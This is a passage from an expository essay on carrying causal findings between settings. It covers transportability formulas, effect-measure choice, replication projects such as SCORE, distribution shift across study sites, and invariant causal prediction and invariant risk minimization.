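In Los Angeles, the effect is 0.26 among fluent speakers and 0.14 among the rest. Reweighting these figures to 70 per cent fluent gives 0.22, which is wrong in both cases. If people become fluent younger in New York, the mark is on language skills, and the Los Angeles average applies unchanged. If New York's population is older, the mark is on age, and the researchers need to know people's ages. The language test results look the same in both cases, so, as with Simpson's paradox, researchers can't tell from the numbers alone which formula is right.

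In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, the variable that differs lies between the treatment and the outcome. A hypothetical drug protects the heart partly by lowering cholesterol. Among people with low cholesterol, 90 per cent stay healthy on the drug and 80 per cent without it. Among people with high cholesterol, the figures are 70 and 60 per cent. In Los Angeles, 80 per cent of people on the drug have low cholesterol. In New York, where cholesterol responds less to the drug, 50 per cent do. Without the drug, 20 per cent have low cholesterol in both cities.

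The effect in Los Angeles is 0.86 − 0.64 = 0.22. The correct effect in New York is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16, which comes from

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid x),$$

where z is now cholesterol. The formula for age would use New York's overall cholesterol levels for both groups. It would give an effect of 0.10, because it leaves out the part of the benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol.

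The cholesterol formula allows hidden factors to affect both drug-taking and health, but it assumes that no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and either drug-taking or health. If a hidden factor does affect both drug-taking and cholesterol, researchers could still replace P\*(z | x) with the result of an experiment in New York that measured only cholesterol.

### When no formula exists

Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, describe a respiratory therapy that researchers have tested in a city and want to use in a rural region. Suppose unrecorded differences in wealth affect both who gets the therapy and who recovers. In the rural region, 80 per cent of people who get the therapy recover, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The therapy may raise everyone's chance of recovery from 40 to 80 per cent. Or it may do nothing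 there, with only the rich getting it and recovering more often anyway. Both explanations fit the rural records, and the city experiment can't show which is right, because recovery may work differently in the city. The effect could be 0.4 or 0, so no formula based on these data can be right in both cases.

If no hidden factor affected both treatment and recovery, a mark on recovery would cause no difficulty, because the rural records alone would show the effect.

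Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if the available data determine it uniquely in every model that fits the selection diagram. They test for this with the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting probabilities. Under conditions we can check on the graph, the rules let us drop an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention. The aim is an expression in which the new setting appears only in terms without a "do". We can then get those terms by observing the new setting, and the terms with a "do" from the original experiment.

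Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that this test is complete for causal effects, meaning that if the rules can't produce such an expression, no formula exists. In 2013 they published an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists. The completeness result assumes that any variable might alter the effect of any other, so an agent that can rule out some of these interactions may be able to transport more effects.

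### Assuming that a ratio stays constant

Suppose an experiment finds that a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack from 20 to 10 per cent. In another city the risk without the drug is 40 per cent, and nobody knows why. A selection diagram would therefore need a mark on the outcome, and the diagram alone would give no formula for the drug's effect in that city. A doctor might still predict the effect by assuming that some summary of it is the same in both cities.

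| What stays constant | Value in the experiment | Predicted risk with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −10 points | 30% |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 20% |
| Survival ratio (chance of avoiding a heart attack) | 1.125 | 32.5% |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 22.9% |

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that the risk difference is the least likely of these measures to stay constant, because a difference that is possible in one group can be impossible in another. If a treatment raises the risk from 27 to 85 per cent in one group, it can't add the same 58 points in a group whose risk is already 46 per cent, since the total would exceed 100 per cent. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) replies that such arguments depend on describing each group by its risk without treatment, which is merely the description people find easiest to interpret. Describing the groups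 differently can favour another measure.

In *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues instead base the choice on a mechanism in which biological "switches" turn a treatment's effect on or off. Suppose a drug prevents a heart attack in half of the people who would otherwise have one, and never causes one. If that proportion is the same everywhere, the risk ratio is 0.5 everywhere. Now suppose a drug causes a reaction in 10 per cent of the people who would otherwise avoid it, and never prevents one. If this proportion is also constant, the survival ratio is 0.9 everywhere. This drug raises a risk of 20 per cent to 28 per cent, a risk ratio of 1.4. If we applied that ratio to people whose risk was already 80 per cent, we would predict a risk of 112 per cent. The paper therefore supports Sheps's 1958 recommendation to use the risk ratio for treatments that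 reduce risk and the survival ratio for those that increase it.

Huitfeldt and colleagues concluded that selection diagrams might not help with this kind of reasoning, and might be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Carlos Cinelli and Judea Pearl replied in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, which Pearl (2019) announced under the same title. They refine selection diagrams to represent separate mechanisms behind one outcome, only some of which may differ between settings. They then show when a quantity such as the chance that a drug prevents an expected heart attack is the same in both populations, and give bounds for cases where some conditions fail. They argue that an ordinary diagram doesn't lead to Huitfeldt's results because it leaves open the form of the outcome's equation, and that the results follow once researchers add the constraint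 on that equation.

The two sides largely agree on what makes transport possible here. Huitfeldt and colleagues are right that an ordinary selection diagram isn't enough, but a diagram can include the missing assumption, as Cinelli and Pearl correctly argue. Either way, transport requires a reason to believe that the switches are equally common in both populations and unrelated to people's risk without the treatment.

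Some evidence comes from the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical studies. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) quotes its report that, for treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome, risk ratios vary less between studies than survival ratios do. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) explains that comparisons like this can mislead when the outcome is rare, because survival ratios are then always close to 1. If a drug raises a 1 per cent risk to 2 per cent in one place and 4 per cent in another, the survival ratios are 0.99 and 0.97, while the risk ratios are 2 and 4. But this distortion makes survival ratios look more stable, so it can't explain the Handbook's finding. As of 2016, the switch approach applied only to yes/no outcomes, and so not to the weight of a tomato crop.

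### Bounds when only part of an effect carries over

Even without an exact formula, data from other settings may narrow the range of possible answers. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a method for finding the highest error rate a classifier could have in a setting that nobody has observed. The method searches all the causal models that fit both the selection diagram and the data for the one in which the classifier makes mistakes most often.

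In a simple example, the classifier predicts a yes/no variable Y from another, X, and a hidden factor may affect both. Y can respond to X in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combining these with the two values of X gives eight cases, so a model is a list of eight probabilities, and a standard optimization method finds the model in which a classifier does worst. The new setting shares its mechanism for Y with one known setting and its mechanism for X with another. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong 11 per cent of the time in the first setting and 6 per cent in the second. In the new setting it could be wrong up to 18 per cent of the time, and no other classifier has a better guarantee.

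For larger problems, the researchers use neural networks in place of the lists of probabilities. They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to recognize digits of five or more. The colour agreed with the correct answer 90 per cent of the time in one setting and 80 per cent in another, and the diagram allowed this link to change in the new setting. If the link reversed, a classifier with standard training could be wrong about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers repeatedly generated a worst case and retrained the classifier on all the worst cases so far. This reduced the maximum error to about 25 per cent, the lowest possible in this task. Standard training doesn't use the diagram, so the comparison is uneven.

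### Bandits that start with other settings' experiments

An agent that can act in the new setting can use such bounds to decide what to try. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, study a bandit agent that acts by setting variables in a known causal graph and has data from other settings. In one of their examples, the agent can set two yes/no variables, A and B. An earlier experiment elsewhere set only B and let A vary as it normally would. A and B produce the reward in the same way in both settings, but the way A arises may differ.

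When B was set to 0 in the earlier trials, A was 1 in 83.25 per cent of them, and all of those succeeded. Also setting A to 1 would have changed nothing in those cases, so the action A = 1, B = 0 must succeed at least 83.25 per cent of the time. When B was set to 1, 29.65 per cent of trials had A = 0 and succeeded. Another 49.75 per cent had A = 1, and their outcomes with A = 0 are unknown. The action A = 0, B = 1 therefore succeeds at most 29.65 + 49.75 = 79.4 per cent of the time. This is less than the first action's minimum of 83.25 per cent, so the agent can discard A = 0, B = 1 without trying it. It can also discard A = 1, B = 1, which succeeds at most 79.6 per cent of the time.

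The agent then estimates the highest plausible reward of each remaining action from its own results, and moves any estimate outside the action's bounds to the nearest bound. It takes the action with the highest resulting value. In three simulated tasks, this agent lost less reward than one that used the same graph but no data from elsewhere. However, Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, later corrected an assumption behind the bounds, changed how the agent estimates the highest plausible reward, and replaced the original results. They also say that the improvement in the second task did not establish the benefit of one type of bound, though they had first thought it did.

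The 2026 paper shows how several settings can each supply part of an answer. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and C affects the reward Y, while a hidden factor affects both B and Y. The agent can set A but not C. For example, A might be a drug and C blood pressure, which a laboratory can control but a clinic can't. One setting provides records that show how C responds in ordinary circumstances, and another provides experiments that set both A and C. The effect of A in the new setting is then

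$$P^*(y\mid do(a))=\sum_{b,c}P^{1}(c\mid a,b)\,P^{2}(b,y\mid do(a,c)),$$

where the numbers 1 and 2 mark the two settings. C may work differently in the second setting, but this doesn't matter, because the experiment there set C directly. An experiment that the agent could never repeat can therefore help it choose an action.

Park and Lee guarantee good performance only if the bounds are valid, and they assume the other settings' probabilities are known exactly. In practice, these probabilities are estimated from experiments and the diagram may be wrong, so the bounds may be invalid. An agent that discards its best action because of an invalid bound will never collect the results that would correct the mistake, much like the agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it from trying kelp.

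### One map for every intervention

The usual theory covers one effect at a time. Felekis and colleagues instead look for a single map that turns the original setting's probabilities, under every intervention of interest, into those of the new setting. They borrow the idea from causal abstraction, a theory of how causal models of one system at different levels of detail relate to each other. Those models can have different variables, but here both settings share the same variables, graph and interventions, and the map changes only the mechanisms that differ. If an exact map exists, every effect carries over at once, but sometimes no single map exists even though the usual formulas can transport several effects separately.

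When there is no exact map, an approximate one can still produce an interval for each effect. A method called TraCA searches for the map with the smallest worst-case error across all new settings within a chosen distance of the original, then uses the remaining error to calculate the intervals. This works even when no formula exists or there is no data from the new setting.

The agent has to supply an assumption about how the settings differ. For example, suppose each millilitre of feed adds 0.2 kg of fruit in one greenhouse, and the agent believes the effect in a second greenhouse differs by at most 0.05 kg per millilitre. Four millilitres should then add between 0.6 and 1.0 kg in the second greenhouse. If the agent also knows that the effect there is at least as large as in the first, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.0 kg.

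The researchers tested TraCA on simulated data and on a real ecological dataset. The intervals contained the true effect when the chosen distance was at least as large as the actual change required. Where both kinds were informative, intervals that also used the expected direction of the change were several times narrower than those based on distance alone. In some cases, only the directional intervals were narrow enough to be useful. The practical algorithm assumes linear relationships with added noise. The guarantee no longer holds if the chosen distance is too small, so the agent still needs some knowledge of how much the settings could differ.

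### Who draws the diagram

All these methods except the simplest reweighting need a selection diagram or something like it, and an agent entering a new greenhouse may not know where to put the marks. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one setting, but reply that any principled causal conclusion from observational data needs similar judgments about what the researcher has left out. In their view, a diagram makes the assumptions visible, so people can dispute them and see how much the conclusion depends on each one.

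The reply is a good answer to anyone who would carry over a result without drawing a diagram, since that person is also making an assumption, which is that the differences don't matter. It is less helpful to an agent that doesn't know which diagram is right. Data can sometimes rule out a diagram, but they can't always show which one is right. In the language example, an agent that considers the two explanations equally likely should predict an average effect of 0.23 in New York. Testing more people's language skills won't change those odds, but asking a few hundred New Yorkers their age would.

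## What replication projects show about imperfect repetition

An agent that doesn't know how two settings differ can repeat the experiment in the new setting and see whether the result changes. Researchers call this replication. Over the past decade or so, large teams have tried to replicate hundreds of published findings, and their results give some idea of how often the differences between trials don't matter. But researchers disagree about what counts as repeating an experiment, and a different result the second time has several possible causes.

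### What counts as a repetition

Suppose a psychologist finds that telling people they are late for a talk makes them less likely to help a stranger on the way. A direct replication follows the same procedure with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by another method, perhaps by hurrying people with a loud clock. Direct replication assumes that changing the participants, place and date doesn't change the probabilities of the results, as long as the procedure stays the same.

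The social psychologists Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack argued in 2014 that exact repetition is an illusion. The same words can affect people differently in another country or decade, so an identical procedure may test a different idea. On their view, the symmetry is between studies that create the same state of mind, even if their procedures differ. This worry is reasonable, but a state of mind is hard to observe, so a researcher who dislikes a failed replication can always say that it didn't create the right one.

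In *What Is a Replication?*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2020) tried to dissolve the dispute. He defines a replication as an experiment that resamples the components the researcher treats as random draws from a larger population, such as participants, and keeps the other components fixed. The study with the clock is a replication if the warning about lateness stands for all the ways of hurrying people, because the warning is then a random component. If the researcher cares only about that warning, the study is a different experiment. The symmetry here is exchangeability across draws of the random components.

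Someone still has to decide which components those are. *What is a replication*, a textbook chapter, notes that changing the laboratory's temperature makes little difference to some experiments but turns others into a different study. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery is too restrictive about what people may generalize from replications and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalizability. As with the greenhouses, a judgment of exchangeability doesn't require random sampling. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication and calls Machery's proposal a misleading "semantic shift".

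Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study that would give diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim whatever its outcome. A result that agrees with the claim must raise confidence in it, and one that disagrees must lower it. They think researchers copy procedures mainly because their theories are too weak to predict which features matter. Researchers have to judge, before they see the result, that the known differences between the two studies are too unimportant to excuse a failure, but the studies needn't be exchangeable.

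Nosek and Errington complain that many conceptual replications meet only half of this definition, because researchers count successes in favour of the claim but don't count failures against it. Probability theory rules out this combination. If C is the claim, S is success and F is failure, then

$$P(C)=P(S)\,P(C\mid S)+P(F)\,P(C\mid F).$$

Suppose an agent gives the claim a probability of 50 per cent and thinks the replication has a 60 per cent chance of success. If success would raise its confidence to 70 per cent, failure must lower it to 20 per cent. The two changes can differ greatly in size. If success has only a 10 per cent chance and would raise confidence to 90 per cent, failure lowers it only to 46 per cent. A researcher may therefore treat failure as weak evidence against the claim when success was unlikely, but may not ignore it.

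### Whether one rule covers every case

Norton (2021), in *Replicability of Experiment*, argues that no general principle determines what a replication proves. Successful replications usually support a result and failed ones usually count against it, but he gives cases in which at least some scientists rejected this interpretation.

| Case | Record of repetition | Conclusion | Background fact behind it |
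|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and stomach ulcers | Laboratories around the world found the same bacterium | The link is real | Some bacteria can survive in stomach acid |
| Cold fusion | In a 1989 review, 5 experiments found excess heat and 13 didn't | Most scientists rejected it | Fusion should have released about a billion times more neutrons than its discoverers reported |
| Dayton Miller's "ether wind" | A respected physicist found a wind where an earlier experiment had found none | Relativity survived | Changes in temperature could disturb the apparatus |
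| Healing by distant prayer | Some controlled trials found a benefit | Sceptics were unmoved | Nothing suggests that prayer would show up in recovery statistics |

Norton explains the differences by background facts about the conditions under which a real effect would appear and about what could imitate or hide it. Repeating an experiment with new staff, materials and laboratories rules out some imitations, but it doesn't test whether the experiment could have revealed the effect.

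In 2000 the physician Leonard Leibovici ran a spoof trial. He arranged prayers for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and found that this group had had shorter stays. He later explained that if an effect's starting probability is close to zero, even a correctly designed trial can't change that probability much.

So Norton accepts no symmetry that covers all experiments, only particular judgments that rest on local facts. *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* replies that scientists use replication to decide which background facts to trust. The ulcer case supports this reply, since repeatedly finding the bacterium presumably helped overturn the belief that nothing could live in stomach acid. Replication can therefore improve the agent's knowledge of which differences matter, but the agent already needs some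 of that knowledge to interpret the first replication.

### Testing 274 claims again

The largest recent test is part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to study the credibility of social and behavioural science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The organizers chose 1,500 eligible papers mostly at random, but which replications went ahead depended on cost and on who was available to run them.

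Each team had to judge which features of the original study mattered. If a study from 2009 used President Obama as an example, should a new one use Obama, the current American president or the leader of the participants' own country? Reviewers, often including one of the original researchers, checked each plan in advance. Some teams collected new data, and others found existing data that the original researchers hadn't used.

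A replication usually counts as successful if it gives a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. A result is significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. By this test, 55.1 per cent of the claims replicated, or 49.3 per cent counting each paper once. Another 9.7 per cent of papers gave a significant result with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

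Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. A hypothetical pair of studies with the project's median correlations and sample sizes can show why the criteria give different results. The original study has a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and the replication has a correlation of 0.10 among 545.

| Criterion | Papers that passed | Result for the imagined pair |
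|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant, with the same pattern | 49.3% | Success |
| The original estimate lies within the replication's 95% interval | 28.6% | Failure, because the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18 |
| The two studies together give a significant result | 74.8% | Success |

Using the replication's interval in this way ignores the error in the original estimate. Combining the studies counts the original evidence a second time, and the project had selected that evidence because it was positive. For the imagined pair, sampling error in both studies could just about explain the gap, so this pair alone wouldn't show that the two settings differed.

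### Telling the causes apart

If an original study and its replication were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to have the larger effect. In SCORE, the replication had the smaller effect in 126 of the 157 papers that allowed the comparison. Chance would almost never produce such an imbalance, so the pairs weren't exchangeable.

But selecting positive results also breaks the symmetry, so the imbalance doesn't show that the settings differed. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 everywhere and many teams each study 206 people. About 30 per cent of the teams will get a significant positive result, and the correlations in those studies will average 0.18. If journals publish only these studies, replications will average 0.10 and the effect will seem to have shrunk by almost half. Researchers who try several analyses and report the most impressive one inflate the original results further,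 and some of the original effects may not exist.

SCORE can measure only part of this selection. The project tried to replicate only positive claims, but this rule excluded few results because 89.6 per cent of all claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant. Most of the filtering probably happened before publication, and the journals contain no record of unpublished studies.

If the original estimates were right, low power (too small a chance of detecting a real effect) explains few of the failures. The median replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people has only about a 65 per cent chance of a significant result. Some failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that were much smaller than the original studies suggested.

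Another part of SCORE shows how much results can vary when different analysts use the same data. In *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science reports that at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, and 74 per cent reached the same conclusion. The participants, place and date were identical, so differences between settings caused none of this variation.

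Real differences between settings are the hardest cause to isolate. Most claims in SCORE had one replication, and a single comparison can't distinguish an inflated original estimate from an effect that is weaker in the new setting. The direction of the change helps somewhat, because random differences between settings should raise an effect about as often as they lower it. By themselves, then, they can't explain why 80 per cent of the replications found smaller effects. But they can contribute if journals select studies from settings where the effect was unusually strong. Researchers may also choose such settings deliberately, for example by first testing an energy-saving scheme on rich households with plenty of energy to save.

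### How much measured differences explain

Researchers can divide the gap between two studies' results into parts if they have data on individual participants. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023) does this in steps. For example, if an energy-saving scheme cut consumption by 10 per cent in the original study and by 4 per cent in the replication, the gap to divide is 6 percentage points.

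1. The researchers reweight the households in the replication to match the incomes in the original study. If the estimate rises to 7 per cent, the change in incomes accounts for 3 of the 6 points.
2. They also match how the scheme affected some intermediate variable, such as how often people checked their meters. If the estimate rises to 8 per cent, this accounts for 1 more point.
3. The remaining 2 points come from chance, changes in procedure or characteristics that nobody measured.

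If journals favoured the original study because its result was positive, the calculation needs a further correction. In several pairs of real behavioural experiments, the researchers found little evidence that measured differences contributed much to the gap. Sometimes the data were too noisy to tell, and in other cases the researchers found strong evidence that something unmeasured mattered.

Projects that run one experiment at many sites give clearer evidence, because nobody selects the sites by their results. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, using data from two such projects. In Many Labs 1, laboratories volunteered to rerun well-known psychology experiments. In the Pipeline project, the organizers chose laboratories where they expected the original findings to hold and invited them to test claims about moral judgment.

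For each hypothesis, the researchers took every pair of sites, used the results at one to calculate a 95 per cent prediction interval for the result at the other, and checked whether the interval contained the actual result. Intervals calculated as if the sites were identical contained it too rarely, even in the Pipeline project. Intervals adjusted for measured characteristics such as age, gender and political views also contained it too rarely, and some did worse than the unadjusted ones because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjusting for covariate shift was therefore not enough to make the intervals reliable, even among laboratories trying to run the same experiment.

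### Comparing the two kinds of shift

The rest of the difference is conditional shift, meaning that similar people respond differently. Jin and colleagues wanted to compare its size with the size of the covariate shift. In a trial that treats half the participants, let φ be twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one, so that the average of φ is the treatment effect. Let P be the known site and Q the new one, and let φ_P(X) be the average of φ at P among people with characteristics X. The two measures are

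$$t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\bigl|E_Q[\phi-\phi_P(X)]\bigr|}{\mathrm{sd}_P\bigl(\phi-\phi_P(X)\bigr)},\qquad t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{(E_Q[X_\ell]-E_P[X_\ell])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_\ell)}}.$$

The measure of conditional shift, on the left, is the part of the change in effect that the characteristics don't explain, divided by the standard deviation at P of what they leave unexplained. The measure of covariate shift, on the right, is how much the sites typically differ on the L measured characteristics, in standard deviations.

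On this scale, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. Adjustment still failed because measured characteristics explained little of how people responded. Suppose the explained part of φ has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the unexplained part a standard deviation of 2. If each part shifts upwards by a tenth of its standard deviation, the explained part adds 0.02 to the effect and the unexplained part adds 0.2. Adjusting for the characteristics then removes only 0.02 of the 0.22 difference, or 9 per cent. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in measured characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between sites.

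### Many small random differences

Why would differences that nobody measured be about as large as the ones that somebody did? Jin and colleagues propose a model in which a new site comes about in three steps:

1. Divide the original population into a very large number of equally common small groups, according to everything that affects the response, measured or not.
2. Multiply the size of each group by its own random positive number, then rescale the groups so that their shares add up to 100 per cent.
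3. Draw the participants at random from this altered population and assign the treatment as before.

The symmetry is in the second step. The random numbers are independent and identically distributed, so relabelling the groups does not affect the joint probability of the changes. No characteristic is more likely to shift than any other, which is why the measured ones are informative about the rest.

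As the groups become smaller and more numerous, the difference between two sites in the average of any quantity ψ becomes approximately normal, with variance

$$\left(\frac1{n_P}+\frac1{n_Q}\right)\mathrm{Var}(\psi)+\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[\psi\mid X,U]\bigr).$$

Here n_P and n_Q are the numbers of participants, U stands for the unmeasured characteristics, and δ is the strength of the random changes. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second doesn't shrink as the studies add participants. In the hierarchical model of the greenhouses, the spread τ between true effects sets a similar limit.

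Ignoring the second term is a bigger mistake in large studies than in small ones. Suppose δ is 0.1 and ψ depends only on people's characteristics. With 100 people at each site, a 95 per cent interval that allows only for sampling error contains the new site's average about 89 per cent of the time. With 10,000, it does so only about 22 per cent of the time, because the interval is much narrower but the sites differ as much as before.

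The same δ applies to measured and unmeasured characteristics. For the outcome, part of the variance comes from the random assignment of the treatment, which works the same way at both sites. The standardized conditional shift therefore tends to be no larger than the covariate shift. This leads to a simple prediction interval for the effect at a new site:

$$\hat\theta_w \pm \hat t_X\,\hat s.$$

The interval is centred on the effect after adjustment for measured characteristics, and s is the standard deviation of the part of φ that those characteristics don't explain. If the adjusted effect is 0.4, the measured characteristics typically differ by 0.1 standard deviations, and s is 2, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The calculation uses participants' characteristics from the new site but not their outcomes.

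These intervals reached 95 per cent coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals that allowed for the worst possible conditional shift also reached it, but were much wider. Researchers can instead estimate the usual ratio of the two shifts from results for other hypotheses at the same sites, and use it in place of the fixed limits of plus and minus one. This gave coverage close to 95 per cent, with intervals nearly as short as if the true ratio were known.

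The model alone doesn't guarantee coverage this high. With many uncorrelated characteristics, it implies that the ratio of the two shifts is roughly normal with a standard deviation of at most 1, so the ratio lies between −1 and 1 at least 68 per cent of the time. These two projects had higher coverage, but another group of sites might not.

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to sites that try to run the same study and differ only through many small accidents. If one study recruits university students and the next recruits only middle-aged people, the change has a definite direction and the model may not apply. The interval could be too wide, because a large difference in age may not come with an equally large hidden difference. It could also be much too narrow. Suppose a new site pays its participants, the old one relied on volunteers, and the two groups match in age, gender and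 politics. The measured shift and the width of the interval are then both close to zero, even if paid participants respond very differently from volunteers.

### Hidden moderators

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect, and a hidden moderator is one that nobody has recognized. Researchers often suggest a hidden moderator when a replication fails, and sometimes they are right. Nosek and Errington describe Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that the vagus nerve releases a chemical. Other researchers, and Loewi himself, later failed to repeat it. The original experiment used winter frogs, and the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts are much less sensitive to the chemical. Further experiments supported the revised claim that the result depends on the type of frog.

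The conditional shifts in Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project also show that unmeasured differences affect results, even when laboratories follow the same procedure. But this doesn't make a hidden moderator the likely explanation of any particular failure. Suppose an agent starts with three hypotheses about a published effect. It expects a replication to fail 5 per cent of the time if the effect is real everywhere, half the time if the effect depends on a hidden moderator, and 97.5 per cent of the time if there is no effect.

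| Hypothesis | Before any replication | After one failure | After failures at two unrelated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real everywhere | 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Depends on a hidden moderator | 10% | 11% | 6% |
| No effect | 40% | 84% | 94% |

After one failure, the hidden moderator accounts for two thirds of the agent's remaining belief that the effect exists, so someone defending the effect will naturally appeal to it. But the failure barely raises the probability of the moderator, and a second failure lowers it.

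A hidden moderator is an excuse when a researcher proposes it only after a failure and never uses it to predict anything. Season was not an excuse in Loewi's frog experiments, because it predicted which new experiments would work. Nosek and Errington describe how, when a claim keeps failing, its defenders keep narrowing the conditions under which it should hold, until it no longer implies anything about new experiments.

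Forecasts provide a little more evidence that most failed replications didn't come from moderators nobody could have suspected, since those failures should have been harder to predict. According to the Center for Open Science, two groups of people predicted the results of SCORE replications with 76 and 78 per cent accuracy on their best measures. Three automated methods were not consistently effective. The forecasters may have recognized weak original evidence, or findings that seemed likely to depend on the setting, but their accuracy alone doesn't show which.

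If a feed worked in one greenhouse and then failed in five others, the first result may have been luck, or it may have depended on something peculiar to that greenhouse. Either way, an agent deciding whether to use the feed in a new greenhouse has the same reason not to expect much from it, unless the agent can find out what was peculiar to the first greenhouse and check whether the new one has it too.

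## Training models on relationships that hold across settings

An agent with records from several greenhouses can check which relationships were the same in all of them, rather than guess what was peculiar to the first one. It can then rely on those relationships in the next greenhouse, though it still has to assume that they will hold there.

### Testing every set of predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a fact about causes. An outcome depends on its full set of direct causes in the same way whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nobody interferes with the outcome itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches for sets of predictors with this property:

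1. List every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome depends on it in the same way in every training setting. If the relationships are linear, both the slopes and the leftover variation must match.
3. Reject the sets that fail.
4. Keep only the predictors that appear in every accepted set.

Suppose the agent wants to predict the weight of a plant's fruit from the amount of light the plant gets and the length of string that supports it. Each unit of light adds one unit of fruit, and growers use one more unit of string for each unit of fruit. Fruit weight and string length each also have some random variation, with a variance of 1. The greenhouses differ only in how much the light varies from plant to plant, with a variance of 1 in greenhouse A and 4 in greenhouse B.

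| Predictors | Slopes in A | Slopes in B | Leftover variance in A | Leftover variance in B | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| Light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| String | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | No |
| Light and string | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Both accepted sets contain light, so the method identifies light as a cause. Predicting from string as well would halve the leftover variance in these two greenhouses. But if the agent then tried to grow more fruit by adding string, it would expect an extra half unit of fruit per unit of string and get no increase.

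The method has at most a 5 per cent chance of naming a false cause, provided each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time. The set of direct causes is then accepted with a probability of at least 95 per cent. When it is accepted, it must contain every variable that all the accepted sets share, and the method names only those variables.

The method may also identify no causes. With only one greenhouse, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the accepted sets have no variable in common. The result is much the same when the greenhouses are nearly identical.

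The agent needs to know that the differences between the settings don't act directly on the outcome or on a hidden factor that affects it. If greenhouse B also had richer soil that nobody recorded, light would fail the test too. The agent doesn't need to know which variables differ, as it would to draw a selection diagram. An agent with one greenhouse can try splitting its records into artificial settings, but only by something the outcome couldn't have affected, such as the planting date rather than the size of the harvest.

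Peters and colleagues illustrate the tests with experiments in which researchers deleted yeast genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the deletion samples than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference. The set containing only YPL273W therefore passes, but the method would name YPL273W as a cause only if every other accepted set also contained it.

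Twenty predictors already give more than a million subsets to test. An image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything the agent is likely to care about.

### A penalty for unstable relationships

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to extend the idea to images. They describe a network trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network learns to recognize the background and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80 per cent of cows are on grass in one country's photographs and 90 per cent in another's, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable.

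Their method, invariant risk minimization, trains a network to build features for which the same final rule is best in every training setting. Enforcing this exactly is hard, so in practice they add a penalty to the training error:

$$\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Here R_e(f) is the error of predictor f in setting e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The number w multiplies all the predictions. If multiplying them by something other than 1 would reduce the error in some setting, the slope in that setting isn't zero, which adds to the penalty.

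Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on the coloured-digit task that Jalaldoust and colleagues later used. Colour predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time in one training setting, 80 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test setting. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time in every setting.

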